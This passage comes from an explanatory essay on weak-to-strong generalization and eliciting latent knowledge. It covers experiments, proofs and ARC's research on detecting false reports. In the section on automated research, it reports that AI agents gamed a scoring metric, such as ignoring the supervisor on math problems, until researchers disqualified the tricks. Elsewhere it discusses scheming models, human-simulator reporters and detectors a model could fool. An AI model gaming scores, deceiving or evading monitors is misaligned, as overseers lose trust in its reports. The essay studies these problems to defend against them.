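|---|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | Over 0.2 even with very weak supervisors; often over 0.5 for the largest students | Confidence loss | About 0.25 → nearly 0.8, for the smallest supervisor and largest student |
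| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors; can exceed 0.4 when the size gap is small | Intermediate models | Higher, especially for large students |
| Chat preferences | About 0.1; almost never over 0.2 | Extra training on the chat text | Higher by about 0.1–0.2 |

Burns and colleagues summarise the language results by saying that a supervisor about as capable as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, typically let GPT-4 recover about half the gap. This slightly overstates how well plain finetuning worked, since in their detailed results the smallest supervisor let the largest student recover a median of about a quarter of the gap.

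The trends with size are more interesting than the averages, because the question is about students far more capable than any available now. On the language datasets, PGR rose as the student got larger, but on the chess puzzles it fell if the supervisor stayed the same. So there is no single trend to extend to superhuman models.

In chess, training in smaller steps helped. The smallest model labelled data for a somewhat larger one, and so on through two intermediate models to the final student. Accuracy kept rising with the size of the student, whereas with a single big step it had levelled off. This follows an old idea in alignment, which is to align a slightly superhuman model and use it to help align the next. But in preliminary tests, smaller steps helped only a little on the language datasets and not at all on chat preferences.

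The result on chat preferences is the most worrying of the three, because developers already use reward models to try to make chatbots behave well. Burns and colleagues concluded that plain training on human feedback would probably work poorly for superhuman models, and that people would need new kinds of techniques.

The evidence supports the idea that the strong models already had much of the relevant knowledge. For the largest models, a prompt with five correctly answered examples worked about as well as finetuning on many of the language tasks. On chat preferences, the student did better when it was first trained to predict the text of the conversations, without being told which replies people preferred. This probably made the relevant concepts easier to draw out in later training.

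Burns and colleagues also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal state. A probe trained on correct labels got 72% of answers right on average, compared with 82% for a model finetuned on correct labels. When they finetuned the model on the weak supervisor's flawed labels before training the probe on correct ones, the probe's accuracy rose to 78%, closing six points of the ten-point gap. Finetuning on flawed labels had made the right answers easier to read from the student's internal state, even though the student's own outputs were less accurate than the probe's.

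A language model has probably seen many of these tasks in its pretraining text, so its knowledge of them may not have been latent. Burns and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment with a vision model that had learned from images without category labels. They trained it on labels from AlexNet, a much older image classifier, and it became considerably more accurate than AlexNet.

### How the confidence loss works

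In plain finetuning, the loss on each example is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the student assigns to the supervisor's label. Whenever the student's answer differs from the label, training pushes it towards the label. This is useful when the student has learned the wrong task, but harmful when it has learned the right task and the label is wrong.

The confidence loss adds a term that pushes the student to be surer of its own answer. In simplified form, with a weight *a* between 0 and 1,

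loss = (1 − *a*) × cross-entropy with the supervisor's label + *a* × cross-entropy with the student's own current answer.

This has the same effect as training on a mixture of the two answers. Suppose the student thinks the answer is "yes" and *a* is 0.4. If the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.4, the student's target is

0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.64.

The student therefore keeps its answer of "yes", even though the supervisor leaned towards "no". If the supervisor instead gives "yes" a probability of only 0.1, the target is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.46, and the student changes its answer to "no". With plain finetuning, the targets would have been 0.4 and 0.1, and the student would have changed its answer to "no" in both cases. A larger *a* would let the student keep "yes" in the second case too.

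In the film review example, most of the labels are on straightforward reviews, and from these the student can learn to judge whether the reviewer liked the film. Some reviews are sarcastic, and the supervisor mistakes them for praise although the student can classify them correctly. Plain finetuning would gradually teach the student to make the same mistake, and the extra term works against that.

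But the term strengthens whatever answer the student already favours, whether right or wrong. The supervisor's labels therefore have to provide most of the training signal at the beginning, or the student would only become surer of its first guess. If the student has already learned to predict the supervisor, its own answers are the supervisor's answers, so the term doesn't push it towards the truth.

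Burns and colleagues found that the loss improved results on most of the language datasets. On many of them, the student recovered nearly the whole gap even with the smallest supervisors. The loss did slightly worse than plain finetuning with smaller students. It also helped little or did some harm when supervisor and student were close in size, or on datasets where larger models did worse even with correct labels.

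### How far students copy mistakes

Since a perfect imitator has a PGR of 0, the good results depend on the student not learning its labels too well. Burns and colleagues saw students start to learn them too well during training. On chat preferences, when the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then started to fall before the end of the first pass through the data.

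If training had stopped at the best moment, the students' PGR would have been about 5 percentage points higher on chat preferences and about 15 points higher on the language datasets. This isn't a usable method, because finding the best moment requires the correct answers. Stopping according to the weak labels instead still left the language students about 10 points short of the best result.

Agreement between student and supervisor is another sign of copying. On yes-or-no questions,

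agreement = supervisor's accuracy − student's new mistakes + supervisor's mistakes that the student repeats,

with each quantity as a share of all the questions. The student in the earlier example that repeats 150 of its supervisor's 400 mistakes and makes 100 new ones agrees with it on 600 − 100 + 150 = 650 of the 1,000 questions. Agreement above the supervisor's accuracy, 60% here, means the student repeats more old mistakes than it makes new ones. With plain finetuning, Burns and colleagues often found agreement well above the supervisor's accuracy, so these students were partly imitators.

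The confidence loss considerably lowered the students' agreement with the labels they had trained on, mostly because they repeated fewer of the errors in those labels. In a few cases, the student agreed with the correct answers more often than with the labels.

Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed less with their supervisor's mistakes than smaller students did, even though they trained on the same labels and without early stopping. This may be surprising, since larger students have more capacity to learn their supervisor's quirks.

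This result is very encouraging for anyone who hopes to learn from experiments, because nobody would have derived the pattern from the training objective, and it gets more favourable as models grow. A pretrained model may have trouble fitting a smaller model's mistakes, at least with limited data. Other researchers had noticed something similar when they trained one network to copy another. In further tests with artificial errors, Burns and colleagues found that students generalised better when the errors were harder to imitate. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives a mathematical version of this idea, in which a student picks up only the supervisor's errors that it can express with its existing main features.

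But the trend concerns the mistakes of small language models. Training gives a large model little reward for learning those mistakes and much more for learning the ones people make.

### Results on newer models

Several groups have since run similar experiments on other models. Goel and colleagues used 15 of the same language tasks and 12 pairs of openly available models, with supervisors of 1–3 billion parameters and students of 7–9 billion. They trained the students with the confidence loss, and these were the average accuracies:

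| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student after training on weak labels | 82.5% |
| Ceiling (student trained on correct labels) | 86.3% |

The PGR from these averages is (82.5 − 79.2) / (86.3 − 79.2), or about 0.46. So the basic effect isn't unique to OpenAI's models, though the gap in model size was much smaller here than the largest gaps in OpenAI's experiments.

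Goel and colleagues also found that elicitation was only part of the explanation. On questions that the ceiling model got right and the supervisor got wrong, the trained student was right 71.9% of the time, and those answers must have come from its own knowledge. But on questions that the supervisor got right and the ceiling model got wrong, the student was still right 42.2% of the time, so it had apparently learned something from its supervisor that finetuning on correct labels hadn't brought out. The ceiling therefore doesn't quite capture all of the model's knowledge, and a student can in principle have a PGR above 1.

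*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) tested a method meant to stop students from learning their supervisors' mistakes. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model supervised a 70-billion-parameter one on school mathematics problems, the method raised PGR from 7% to 120%, but it raised the student's accuracy only from 75.2% to 81.5%. These figures imply that the supervisor and the ceiling were less than six points apart, so a small improvement in accuracy produced a very large change in PGR. The result was more impressive on a harder set of mathematics problems, where the gap was about 20 points. PGR rose from 36% to 121%, and accuracy rose from 18.2% to 35.2%.

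Large gaps in capability between supervisor and student remain a problem. *EnsemW2S* (2025), which combines several weak models into a better supervisor, reports a PGR above 1 when GPT-2-medium supervised GPT-2-large. But when the smallest GPT-2 supervised the largest GPT-2 or bigger models, the students didn't improve even though their supervisors had become more accurate. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) found that a 7-billion-parameter student improved much more with a supervisor of its own size than with one of 1.5 billion parameters. These results look more like OpenAI's results on chess than its results on the language datasets.

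Chat preferences have also remained difficult for existing methods. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had a half-billion-parameter Qwen model supervise a newer 4-billion-parameter one. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the best PGR they got was 0.23.

They then gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model made by Anthropic. The copies proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings. After a combined 800 hours of work, which cost about $18,000, the copies had a method with a PGR of 0.97.

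This is encouraging for both hopes, because it suggests that much better weak-to-strong methods exist than people had tried, and it is an example of AI systems doing useful alignment research. Most of the methods Wen and colleagues describe are fairly intuitive. One of them, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how reliable the supervisor is on each question and combines the supervisor's label with the strong model's own prediction, which is much the same principle as the confidence loss.

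However, the agents had access to a score based on the correct answers, which nobody will have on questions beyond human ability. They could submit as many attempts as they liked, and they looked for ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On a mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right, and ignored the supervisor. The researchers caught and disqualified tricks like this, but doing so depended on understanding what the agents had done.

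A method found this way would be useful for superhuman models only if it also worked on tasks where nobody could score it. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the project, gives mixed results on transfer. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, while the second-best got 0.75 on mathematics and made results worse on coding. Wen and colleagues also trained Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, with the method that estimates the supervisor's reliability, using Anthropic's own training system. The method improved the result by half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect they hadn't found a good way to draw out the model's preferences, since they had only asked it to choose between "A" and "B" in a single step. The methods tended to exploit features specific to the models and data the agents had used to find them.

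### Why good scores are not enough

People can favour experiments without claiming that a high PGR makes a method safe to use, and Burns and colleagues don't claim this. They present their methods as proofs of concept, none of which worked in every setting. They say that aligning superhuman models when the stakes are high will require an extremely high degree of trust, which "strong benchmark performance alone" won't provide. People will also need to understand exactly when and why a method works.

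They think experiments can help with that too. Anyone can run the basic setup with any two models and any task that has known answers, without waiting for human labellers, so it is easy to change one thing at a time and see the effect. They want to know whether people can estimate a student's errors without correct labels, whether its errors at one scale predict its errors at much larger ones, and whether a reward model that scores well on a test set stays accurate when another model trains to get high scores from it. That last situation is much like the SmartVault's planner searching for plans that look good.

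Another of their open questions was why students did so much better on some tasks than on others, and Goel and colleagues have a partial answer. They measured how similar each student and supervisor were before training by comparing how often the two agreed with how often unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree. (Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of yes-or-no questions.) Students improved more on tasks where they were less similar to their supervisors. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after adjusting for the difference in accuracy between the two models.

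Goel and colleagues point out that a correlation doesn't show that the similarity caused the difference. Testing this would require making two models less alike without making either less capable, and nobody has a good way to do that yet. If similarity is the cause, plans in which AI systems supervise their successors may become less reliable, because among 130 language models, they found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

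## The case for guarantees that rest on measurable assumptions

Someone who agrees that a good score doesn't show a method is safe may still doubt that anyone will find a method that works for every plausible predictor. A middle position is to prove that a method works under certain conditions, then measure whether those conditions hold in the models people train.

Despite his strict standard, Christiano writes in *My research methodology* that he would be "thrilled" if an alignment scheme came to depend on clearly defined quantities that people could measure and describe with scaling laws (formulas, fitted to experiments, for how a quantity changes as models grow). He expects most schemes to depend on a few such quantities anyway. For example, a theorist might show that honesty makes a training problem harder by only a bounded amount, but developers would still need to know whether it makes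 the problem 1.01 times as hard or 101 times as hard.

Such a guarantee applies only when its conditions hold. If nobody can check whether a superhuman model meets one of them, the proof replaces the question of whether the model will report the truth with another question we can't answer.

### The disagreement bound

A result of this form exists for weak-to-strong training. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, consider questions whose answers are numbers, such as how soluble a molecule is, and measure error as the average squared difference from the right answer. The student's pretrained features stay fixed, and training chooses a function of those features from some set of possible functions. They make three assumptions:

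1. The set is convex, which means that a weighted average of any two functions in the set is also in it. The linear functions that a network's last layer can compute form a convex set.
2. The set contains the truth, meaning a function that gives the right answer to every question.
3. Training finds the function in the set whose answers are closest to the supervisor's.

They assume nothing about the supervisor. It follows that

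student error ≤ supervisor error − disagreement,

where the disagreement is the average squared difference between the student's answers and the supervisor's.

The proof is short. For a given question, let t be the true answer, w the weak supervisor's answer and s the student's, and let "avg" mean the average over all questions. Expanding the square gives

avg (w − t)² = avg (w − s)² + avg (s − t)² + 2 avg (w − s)(s − t).

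The left side is the supervisor's error. The first two terms on the right are the disagreement and the student's error, so the bound holds as long as the last term isn't negative.

To see that it isn't, imagine moving the student a small fraction λ of the way towards the truth. The set is convex and contains the truth, so the new function is also in the set. Its disagreement with the supervisor is

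avg (w − s)² + 2λ avg (w − s)(s − t) + λ² avg (s − t)².

Training already found the function closest to the supervisor, so this can't be smaller than avg (w − s)², and the two extra terms add up to at least zero. When λ is very small, the λ² term is negligible beside the λ term, so avg (w − s)(s − t) can't be negative.

If the supervisor's error is 0.20 and the disagreement is 0.08, the student's error is at most 0.20 − 0.08 = 0.12. This could happen, for example, if the supervisor makes two unrelated kinds of mistake. One kind follows a pattern that the student can express with its features, and contributes 0.12 to the supervisor's error. The other kind is noise relative to those features and contributes 0.08. A student that can choose any linear function of its features learns the first kind perfectly and leaves out the second.

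The bound is attractive for ELK because people can measure the disagreement without having the right answers. They could train a model on their own labels and measure how far its answers differ from theirs. If the three assumptions held, they would know that the model was more accurate than they were by at least that amount, on average, on questions like those they had labelled.

### Limits of the bound

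Suppose the set of possible students contains an exact copy of the supervisor. Training picks the copy, because nothing could be closer to the supervisor's answers. The disagreement is zero, and the bound becomes

student error ≤ 0.20 − 0 = 0.20.

The human simulator is such a case. We assume the truth is also in the set, but training doesn't select it. The bound is still correct, but it doesn't guarantee any improvement.

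ARC's original example is even less favourable. The labels are all correct, so the supervisor's error and the disagreement are both zero on the training cases. The theorem concerns averages over the kind of inputs the student trained on, so it doesn't cover the later cases with undetectable tampering.

The assumption that the set contains the truth also matters a great deal, as Charikar and colleagues show by reversing the roles so that an eight-layer network supervised a two-layer one. The supervisor's labels were now nearly correct, and the student's disagreement with them corresponded to how much less accurate it was than the supervisor. A disagreement of 0.08 can therefore mean that the student is either 0.08 better or 0.08 worse than its supervisor, depending on which model has the better features.

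The larger model doesn't always have better features, either. When Charikar and colleagues cut the pretraining data from ten tasks with 2,000 examples each to five tasks with 250 each, the eight-layer network learned worse features than the two-layer one, and weak supervision again produced a student less accurate than its supervisor. People would need to know that a superhuman model's features capture the truth on exactly the questions where they can't check its answers.

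Charikar and colleagues also prove a version in which the truth only has to be close to the set. If the best available function has an error of ε, the bound on the student's error loosens by an amount proportional to √ε. If ε is 0.01, then √ε is 0.1, which cancels the gain of 0.08 unless the constant in front is small. The bound also has terms that account for the limited number of examples the student sees. These shrink only with the fourth root of that number, so halving them takes sixteen times as much data.

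These corrections matter in practice. On artificial data, the student's improvement was almost exactly equal to the disagreement. But Charikar and colleagues also used eight small supervisors to train a much larger model to predict how readily molecules dissolve in fat, and the student's error exceeded the simple bound with all eight. With the best supervisor, the bound (supervisor error minus disagreement) was 0.90, while the student's error was 1.07. The predicted errors were still useful for choosing between students, since the student with the lowest predicted error also had the lowest actual error.

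The original theorem doesn't cover yes-or-no questions. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends it to other measures of error, including cross-entropy, the usual choice for classification. The paper also weakens the convexity requirement, which generally isn't met when training changes the whole network. The result for that case applies to a weighted mixture of several strong models and has an error term that shrinks as the number of models grows, so it doesn't cover the single network a developer would normally train.

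### Why a student might not copy its supervisor

Other proofs of weak-to-strong generalization assume different conditions. For ELK, the most important question is whether the student could have copied its supervisor and, if so, why it didn't.

*A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2024) models a pretrained language model as a mixture of concepts, such as the personas it can adopt. The supervisor's labels show the right concept but contain mistakes. In the paper's example, people want a strong model to talk like a pirate without getting its facts wrong. They ask a weaker model who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, and it answers in pirate style that it was John Wayne, when it was actually Paul Newman.

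Plain finetuning on a supervisor's flawed answers can teach the strong model the mistakes along with the style. In the mathematical version of the problem, if the strong model (the student) is free to move away from its pretrained state, its error is at least the supervisor's squared bias. Keeping the student closer to that state replaces some of the supervisor's bias with the student's original bias, and more data removes neither.

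Somerstep and colleagues suggest a different procedure. Before any finetuning, they prompt the strong model with some of the weak model's answers as examples and ask it to answer the remaining questions. In the example, the strong model adopts the pirate style and names Paul Newman. The researchers then finetune the strong model on these improved answers. They prove that this procedure avoids the limits of plain finetuning if the target combines concepts the strong model already has.

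This setup assumes that the biased supervisor's way of answering isn't one of the strong model's concepts, which rules out the human simulator. That assumption is risky for a model that has learned from human writing. Burns, for instance, expects a very capable language model to have a feature for what people would say. If the model had such a concept, the examples in the prompt would fit it at least as well as they fit the truth.

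*Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) proves a result for a student that does copy its supervisor's labels exactly. "Benign overfitting" means that a model fits every training label, including the wrong ones, and still does well on new questions. In this setup, the supervisor learns from a small number of correct labels and is little better than a coin toss. The student has many more features than training examples and is trained to find the smallest weights that reproduce all of the supervisor's labels.

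This can work because the student's features make the truth stand out. The supervisor's labels contain a faint trace of the truth and a lot of error. The trace falls on a prominent feature of the student's, while the errors spread thinly over a huge number of faint ones. With enough weak labels, the trace adds up to more than the errors do. If R is the ratio of the signal to the error in the student's final answers, its accuracy is

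1/2 + arctan(R)/π.

With R = 1, the student is right 75% of the time, and with R = 10 about 97% of the time.

There can also be too many weak labels. In one of Wu and Sahai's simulations, the supervisor learned from 50 correct labels and the student had 2,500 features. The supervisor's accuracy stayed close to 50%, while the student's rose with the number of weak labels. But Wu and Sahai expect a student trained by gradient descent to start imitating its supervisor once there are far more weak labels than features. They also expect imitation, given enough labels, if the supervisor's mistakes line up with something moderately prominent among the student's features.

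That last condition is worrying for ELK. The belief that the diamond is safe whenever the footage looks fine is a simple, systematic mistake rather than a scattering of small errors, and a model that understands people may well have a prominent feature for it. Researchers could try to measure how prominent such features are in real models, but only on questions where they know the truth.

Both of these proofs treat the student's features as fixed. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study a student whose features change during training. They assume that pretraining has already roughly located the relevant feature, narrowing the search from d dimensions to s. The student then needs roughly s^1.5 examples, up to constants and slowly growing factors. If s is 100 and d is 10,000, that is about 1,000 examples, while a learner without the pretrained knowledge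 would need at least about 10,000. So weak labels can draw out existing knowledge with far fewer examples than they would need to teach it from scratch.

However, Awano and Suzuki assume that the supervisor has already learned the right feature quite accurately, and they guarantee only that the student's error falls to a level that depends partly on the supervisor's error. A supervisor that confused "the diamond is there" with "the diamond seems to be there" wouldn't meet this condition once the two differed.

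| Proof | Main conditions | Could the student copy the supervisor? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charikar and colleagues | Convex set that contains the truth | Yes, but the guaranteed gain is then zero | Error falls by at least the disagreement |
| Somerstep and colleagues, with improved answers | Target is a combination of the student's concepts | The supervisor's bias is not among those concepts | Student avoids the supervisor's bias |
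| Wu and Sahai | Truth stands out in the student's features; suitable number of weak labels | Yes | Nearly perfect student from nearly random labels |
| Awano and Suzuki | Supervisor already close to the truth; pretraining narrows the search | A copy would already be nearly right | Student finds the feature with few examples |

Only Wu and Sahai show that training can favour the truth when an exact copy of the supervisor is available. Their result applies to linear models with idealised, normally distributed features, and it is unclear how closely a large language model resembles such a model. Their theorem still gives experimenters something more specific to measure than whether performance gap recovered (PGR) is high.

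### Explanations in place of samples

ARC has also moved towards conditional guarantees, but by a different route. It wants to predict what a particular network will do by working out how the network computes its outputs. To do this, it uses heuristic arguments, which estimate a quantity from the structure of a computation without proving that the estimate is right.

A typical heuristic is to treat two things as unrelated until someone finds a connection. ARC's *Competing with sampling*, a 2025 post on its research plans, gives an example. Suppose an AI's output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is

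10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Finding this by running the model on random inputs would take about 10¹⁸ runs, while estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million. If someone noticed that the first two conditions always occur together, the estimate would rise from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻¹². Heuristic arguments can be wrong in this way, and better ones can correct them.

This approach assumes that good explanations exist. ARC bases this on what it calls the no-coincidence principle, the principle that if something happens that seems extremely unlikely by a simple heuristic argument, there is a structural reason for it. For example, if a randomly built circuit returned every input unchanged, we would expect to find a reason in how its parts fit together. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has discussed a similar idea to explain why mathematicians believe some unproved statements.

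Nobody has proved the principle in general. Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, thinks it is very likely true, even for large neural networks. In *Returning to ARC*, he treats it as the first of two bets. The second, which he gives less than a 50% chance, is that finding an explanation for a network's behaviour isn't much harder than training the network. People can currently measure how often a language model solves a certain kind of mathematics problem, but they can't work out the rate from its parameters.

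ARC's more precise version is the matching sampling principle. Suppose someone estimates a network's average output by running it on N random inputs. The expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by N. ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation, at most roughly as long as the network, that lets an algorithm do at least as well in about the same time. The algorithm would do this without assuming that unseen inputs resemble the ones it has tried. The explanation is meant for the algorithm, and people might not understand it at all.

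ARC calls an estimator "mechanistic" if it doesn't extrapolate from tested inputs to unseen ones without an explanation, though ARC has no formal definition of the word. Suppose a simple argument suggests that a network's average output is zero, but the network then outputs 1 on a hundred random inputs. Someone who relies on sampling would conclude that the average is about 1. A mechanistic estimator would account for those hundred outputs but keep its old estimate for all other inputs until it had an explanation of why the network outputs 1. This caution makes sense if a model might behave well on the inputs people test and badly on others.

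The explanation could simply contain the answer. ARC closes this loophole by requiring one explanation to work for many related questions chosen at random.

Matching sampling has little value in itself, but ARC expects that an algorithm that does as well as sampling on networks with no particular structure will do far better than sampling on trained networks, which have a lot of structure. It could then estimate the probability of outputs too rare to appear in any test, and developers could train the model to reduce that probability.

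The conjecture makes a strong worst-case claim that an explanation exists for every possible setting of a network's parameters. But finding one may be hopeless if someone has deliberately scrambled the network. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so that nobody can efficiently learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. ARC therefore wants a second algorithm to track the network's training and build up the explanation along the way. The guarantee then covers any training algorithm, on average over the random choices made during training.

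ARC estimates that watching the training might take as much computation as the training itself, which would double the total. It considers this a small burden for avoiding a catastrophe, though the original ELK report set a stricter limit.

### What ARC has shown so far

ARC's early experiments on rare outputs used the internals of trained models. According to the talk *Low probability estimation*, these methods did better than naive sampling. The researchers then moved to simpler networks with random parameters, where they could hope to prove results.

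In 2025, ARC had an algorithm that competes with sampling at estimating what share of directions lie on the correct side of all of a set of random planes. It also had an early version of its algorithm for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are among the simplest neural networks.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents the full result. The algorithm starts from the known distribution of the inputs and approximates the distribution of values in each layer in turn, ending with the output. It describes each distribution with cumulants, a family of statistics that begins with the mean, the variance and the covariance. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* explains that the algorithm does part of the calculation at each layer and then simplifies the result, because otherwise the calculation would soon become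 unmanageable.

The researchers compared this with sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. Their algorithms were more accurate for the same amount of computation, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. The advantage grew as the outputs got rarer, which is encouraging for estimating the probability of a catastrophe.

But all of this concerns wide networks with random parameters. The machine-learning contest platform AIcrowd, which is running a competition with ARC to improve the algorithms, notes that the algorithms break down as networks get deeper. It describes methods for trained networks as the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard". The closest ARC had come by the end of 2025 was a partial solution for a two-layer network in which only the second layer was trained. *Mechanistic Understanding of Multilayer Perceptrons*, a September 2026 talk (Winer, 2026),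 still presents the result for untrained networks.

Real inputs are another problem. Reasoning about a chatbot can't show how many of its users want help with homework, so people have to learn that from data. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* argues that relying on data here is acceptable, because training may have shaped the model to look good to people, whereas nothing has shaped the users' questions that way. ARC has so far done little detailed work on this problem.

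Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete, but he thinks success would greatly reduce the risk of AI takeover.

### Using explanations to find false reports

Estimating how often a model produces catastrophic outputs requires a way to recognise them. ARC's plan uses a detector, perhaps built from several AI systems that investigate the model's output together. ARC acknowledges that a model smarter than the detector could fool it, but mostly sets this problem aside while it works on the estimates.

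The central problem for ELK is that a detector will never catch a human simulator if it judges the footage as an ordinary viewer would. Even a perfect estimate of the rate of detected falsehoods would then be zero.

Explanations might also help by showing why a reporter is accurate on its training questions. Christiano's example is a model that tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. Someone who understood this would know that its answers would get worse after training. Similarly, a human simulator matches the training labels because people could see what had happened in those cases. If an explanation of its accuracy included this fact, one could predict that the simulator would fail when people can't see what has happened, even without an example of the failure.

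ARC has also hoped to check individual outputs. In a 2023 interview with Filan, ARC researcher Mark Xu discussed mechanistic anomaly detection, which means looking for unusual activity inside a network that could signal dangerous behaviour. In the SmartVault, the predicted footage normally looks good because the diamond is still there. If a new plan leads to good footage for another reason, such as a photograph in front of the lens, the system would raise an alarm. It wouldn't need labels for undetectable tampering, and in principle nobody would have to translate the predictor's concepts into human ones.

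If this approach worked, it would deal directly with the case that defeats the disagreement bound. But it depends on being able to tell whether two good-looking results have the same cause. *A Mike's-Eye View*, by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), says that nobody has yet turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. The researcher writes that he can't explain how it would work, and that it is mostly set aside while ARC tries to understand why models perform well.

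In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, former ARC researcher David Matolcsi raises a problem that would remain even if ARC could find explanations. An explanation has a limited size, so it has to leave things out. Matolcsi considers a scheming model, one that behaves well in training while it waits for a chance to do something else. Its hidden plan doesn't affect its training performance, so an explanation of that performance might omit the plan. ARC would need a rule for building explanations that reliably include scheming but leave out everything else irrelevant to performance, and Matolcsi doesn't see how to get one. A commenter who has since returned to ARC replied that ARC had much clearer answers to most of these questions in 2026 than in 2025, though not necessarily more comforting ones.

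The human simulator may be less of a problem here than a scheming model. It uses its model of human judgement to answer every training question, so an explanation of why it gets those questions right would almost certainly have to include that model.

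## Whether the number of reporters that fit the data predicts which one is learned

ARC considers not knowing which reporter SGD would find reason enough to keep looking for a better strategy. A stronger claim is that training will probably produce a dishonest reporter because far more dishonest reporters than honest ones fit the labels. This claim needs a further premise about how training selects among the reporters that fit.

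### The choice as odds

Bayes' rule keeps the parts of the question separate:

odds after training = prior odds × likelihood ratio,

where each term compares the direct translator with the human simulator. The prior odds express how strongly the training process leans towards one of them before it has seen any labels, so they stand for inductive bias. The likelihood ratio is the probability that the translator gives to the observed labels, divided by the probability that the simulator gives to them. With perfect labels, both reporters predict every label, the ratio is 1, and inductive bias decides.

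The number of reporters matters only through the prior odds. Suppose one direct translator and 1,000 dishonest reporters fit all the labels. If training gives them all equal prior weight, the odds are 1,000 to 1 against the translator. If each dishonest reporter instead has a ten-thousandth of the translator's prior weight, the same 1,000 together have a tenth of it, and the odds are 10 to 1 in the translator's favour.

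### When some labels are wrong

Suppose people label 1,000 questions and get 20 wrong because the footage fools them. The human simulator makes the same 20 mistakes, so it predicts all 1,000 labels exactly. The direct translator disagrees with 20 of them. It can account for the labels only by treating them as a noisy version of the truth, with a 2% chance that any one label is wrong. The probability it gives to the full set is

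0.98⁹⁸⁰ × 0.02²⁰ ≈ 2⁻¹⁴¹.

The simulator gives the same labels a probability of 1, so the data favour it over the translator by a factor of about 2¹⁴¹, or 141 bits. This is close to the roughly 138 bits needed to list which 20 labels were wrong.

The simulator's advantage grows by about 0.14 bits with every further label, as long as people keep making predictable mistakes at the same rate. If inductive bias gives the translator a fixed 100-bit advantage for being simpler, the simulator overtakes it after about 700 labels.

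| Labels | Mistakes the simulator predicts | Bits in the simulator's favour |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 141 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 1,414 |
| 1 billion | 1 | 31 |

Only predictable mistakes add to the simulator's advantage. If 10 of the 20 wrong labels were random slips, the simulator would have to treat those as noise too, and its advantage would fall to about 61 bits. This is why Christiano and colleagues say that a fair contest requires zero *systematic* error.

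They mention that some people, including the alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, have seen such errors as the main obstacle to getting a direct translator. They think inductive bias is more likely to be the fundamental obstacle. A training method that favoured the translator with perfect labels would still favour it with sufficiently few mistakes, and they call this allowance the margin of error. By the arithmetic above, a 100-bit preference for the translator would outweigh three predictable mistakes in a billion labels, but not four.

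Christiano and colleagues suggest several ways to keep labelling errors from making training favour the simulator. People could penalise an answer only when it is unambiguously worse than some alternative, rather than whenever it differs from their own. An AI critic could point out how a person might be wrong, and the person could then decline to label the doubtful cases. Better learning methods might need fewer labels. If 10,000 were enough, people could tolerate any error rate well below one in 10,000, provided that the faster method didn't itself favour the simulator. If a handful of wrong labels would make training favour the simulator, those labels should have an unusually large effect on the reporter's answers in confusing situations, so engineers could search for them and recheck them.

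Checking again and asking a critic both work only if someone can recognise the mistake when they look harder. That's plausible for the training cases, since a weak vault AI produces them and tampers only in obvious ways. It becomes less plausible as people add harder cases to make the training data richer.

### What the calculation leaves out

By this arithmetic, a strong student trained on enough of a weak supervisor's labels should learn to imitate the supervisor. Yet OpenAI's students usually became more accurate than their supervisors. A 2025 forum post, also titled *Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, presents this as a puzzle for anyone who thinks of learning as Bayesian updating. Part of its answer is that the student may be unable to imitate the supervisor.

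Suppose a weak model believes that a coin either always lands heads or always lands tails, and gives each possibility a 50% chance. If people sample its predictions one flip at a time, the labels look like the flips of a fair coin. A stronger model may have both of the weak model's hypotheses but lack the hypothesis of a fair coin, in which case it can't reproduce the labels. The post compares this with emulating an old video game console, which takes much more powerful hardware than the console had. Another of its examples is a student with a textbook full of typing errors, who considers only grammatical sentences and so learns roughly what a corrected edition would have taught.

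This explanation is limited because a strong enough model with enough labels will contain a good imitation of its supervisor. According to the post, such a model will probably start mimicking the supervisor at some point. The human simulator is by definition a reporter that has started doing so.

The calculation also treats training as if it weighed all the evidence at once, whereas SGD changes the parameters gradually and a developer decides when to stop. Networks tend to learn simple patterns before they memorise noise. If reporting the truth is the simpler pattern, stopping early could produce the translator even though the simulator has a lower loss. The difference in loss is 141 bits over 1,000 labels, or only about 0.14 bits per label. But if the simulator is the simpler pattern, stopping early makes the simulator more likely.

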